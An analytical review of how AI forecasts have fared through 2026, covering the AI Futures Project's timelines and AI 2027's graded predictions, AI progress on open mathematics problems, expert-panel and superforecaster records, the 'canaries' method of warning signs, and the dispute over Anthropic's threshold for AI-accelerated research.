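Lifland and colleagues call their explanations of the error highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They tried changing both the model's parameters and its structure. One of their leading explanations concerns AI that has nearly reached the Automated Coder level. They also infer that each additional ECI point has recently sped up research more than earlier points did. This fits the group's earlier work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. Those speed-ups later turned out to be larger than the group expected.

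The November update moved the dates much closer. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

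| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's model, restricted to runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

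The earliest date comes from running the model with many parameter values and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs had done so, so fewer than 400 out of 10,000 would remain. If the model lacks some mechanism, this filter will select whatever extreme parameter values best reproduce that mechanism's effect, and the forecast may then be wrong for later dates. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on data from the same company over the same few months.

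### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and those of other team members ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, the blog's author and one of the team, suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible outcomes. It would therefore be unfair to score the scenario as a forecast that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027.

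The many intermediate predictions in AI 2027 are easier to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each with what happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a development expected 13 months after publication takes 20. If everything continued at that pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

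| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The score for the time horizon forecast depends on which version is scored. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph it published, which contained an error.

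The average of 65% also included a large miss on the most important quantity, AI's uplift to research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The shortfall was partly due to a lower estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. Yet within a year, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration, which had been furthest behind schedule, was five months ahead of the scenario.

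Other evidence suggests the opposite. According to Naam, the scenario's time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. The two findings concern different companies, so both could be right. It would still be surprising if AI nearly doubled the pace of research while reliably completing only tasks of about ten minutes. Either researchers gain a great deal from AI that often fails, which is plausible when failures are easy to detect, or one of the measurements is badly wrong.

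### Forecasts of AI mathematics

Outcomes are clearer in mathematics, because the existence of a proof is much less open to dispute than the pace of research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and reports that by December 2026, 32 of the top 100 had been solved in a span of six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025. By the measure AI Impacts applied to other technologies, this is a jump of more than 33 years of progress.

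Few people expected AI to help solve a major open problem as soon as it did. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Less than two years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, working with the company's internal Claude models, as djbinder reports. If the yearly chance of success were constant and added up to 50% by 2054, the probability of a success that early would have been about 4%.

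Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Scored by squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst, his forecast gets 0.86, while a guess of 50% would have got 0.25. He underestimated how quickly AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. He also expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, which was sensible because a benchmark with known answers cannot test whether a model can solve something nobody has solved. The gap turned out to be small. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 and had solved hundreds of open problems by October.

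Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for a prediction that most specialists would have rejected, but one success does not show that he could do it again, because many prominent people make bold predictions about AI and the correct ones get the most attention afterwards.

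None of these forecasts said how many problems would be solved, and any such number would have depended on the definition of "solved". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The success rate is therefore 9% if any result counts, but 6% if only full solutions do. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so the choice of problems can matter even more than the definition. A forecast should list the problems and define what counts as a solution before anyone attempts them.

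### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Todd also reviewed AI forecasts from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions). The table combines the panel's typical answers with some of Todd's own, which were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
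|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

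Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

Todd is probably right that the forecasts have been too low, but reviewing them before the year ends exaggerates the error. In October 2026, a question about the best score at the end of the year can be settled early only if the score has already passed the forecast. Forecasts that were too high stay open until January. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The five misses are also weaker evidence about forecasters than five independent misses would be, because nearly all of them depend on whether the faster pace that began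 in 2024 would continue.

In another survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output and employment by late 2026.

### Extending a trend or adjusting it

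Todd says many of his forecasts were too low because he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. The ECI rose 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, so a halfway forecast would be 11.9 points a year and would fall 3.6 points short after one year. Extending the new trend would have been more accurate, but choosing a midpoint is reasonable when many apparent accelerations are false alarms.

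*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) records both a trend extrapolation and Cotra's own adjustment to it, so the two can be compared. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

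The March verdict was premature because it relied on a single noisy result from February. METR's 95% range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was compatible with both hardly any progress and more than a year's worth. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison inexact, but 27 hours is close to Cotra's median and well inside her range. Her adjusted forecast was a few hours closer than the plain extrapolation.

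More elaborate models have not clearly done better than trend lines. In 2020 Cotra published a forecast, often called Bio Anchors, that estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with biology. Its median date was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds even 2043 rather late, although Cotra's guesses about the compute required, the most speculative part of the model, still look good. Leaving out self-improvement cannot alone explain why the original forecast was late, since AI had barely begun to speed up research when the dates already seemed too late.

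### Naming warning signs in advance

Forecasters can name developments that would show a larger change is close, instead of giving a date. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) call these developments canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They criticise surveys that ask experts for dates because the answers do not show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds.

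In their method, researchers first ask experts in several fields what current AI cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that every route to the larger change must pass through. If A leads to B, C and D, and all three lead to E, which alone leads to the final goal, then A and E are both candidate warning signs. A warning at A would come earlier, but more could still go wrong afterwards.

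Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that performs like an average adult on the mental tasks important to the economy. The milestones came from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. The two researchers drew the map themselves, so it never went through the group discussion that is meant to correct individual errors. They proposed three canaries:

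- **Separable representations.** The system represents the parts of what it perceives separately, so that it can recombine them. Grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory were thought to depend on this.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores and reuses knowledge, which would let it keep learning and revise old conclusions.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system uses concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

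It is hard to say whether AI has reached any of the canaries, because none comes with a test or a passing score. AI can certainly do mathematical reasoning, which the map places after separable representations. Either AI passed that canary some time ago without anyone raising an alarm, or language models learned mathematics in some other way and the map's arrow from one to the other is wrong. AI's flexible memory seems less complete, since current models still lack some of the abilities people use to learn on the job.

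Cremer and Whittlestone say that only trials can show how accurate their method is, and that a canary (an early warning sign) is useful only if it appears some time before the change it signals. They would rather accept some false alarms than miss a major change, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. That is sensible if the response is closer monitoring, but too many canaries would make each one easier to ignore. They also warn that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

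Todd's spring 2026 list of indicators is much less ambitious but easier to check. To find out whether an acceleration had begun, he proposed watching one model's time horizon at 80% success, the ECI scores of the next one or two major models, Anthropic's revenue growth, the price of compute, and any better estimates of uplift. All but the last are published anyway. Such indicators can confirm a change early, but they give no warning before it starts.

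### Anthropic's disputed threshold

A company can also commit itself to a warning sign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing its models' risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, AI crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold is far more precise than a canary because it specifies a quantity and a limit, but people with access to much of the same evidence have disagreed about whether AI has crossed it.

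| Date in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report: not crossed |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share offering: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra: apparently crossed already |

SiliconANGLE reports that even in August Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the dispute is about whether the warning had come.

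Part of the problem is that the measurement is too imprecise for a limit of 2. If the uncertainty around METR's later estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 37%, before allowing for other ways of analysing the data. Readers therefore cannot be confident whether the limit has been crossed. If the limit had been 1.3, the same estimate would have shown almost conclusively that it had been crossed.

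The policy's wording also allows different answers. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.8. That falls short if AI alone must double the pace, but it is enough on Cotra's reading, which requires only a doubled pace with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic could have settled the baseline and the method of attribution when it wrote the rule, and could have let an outside body decide close cases.
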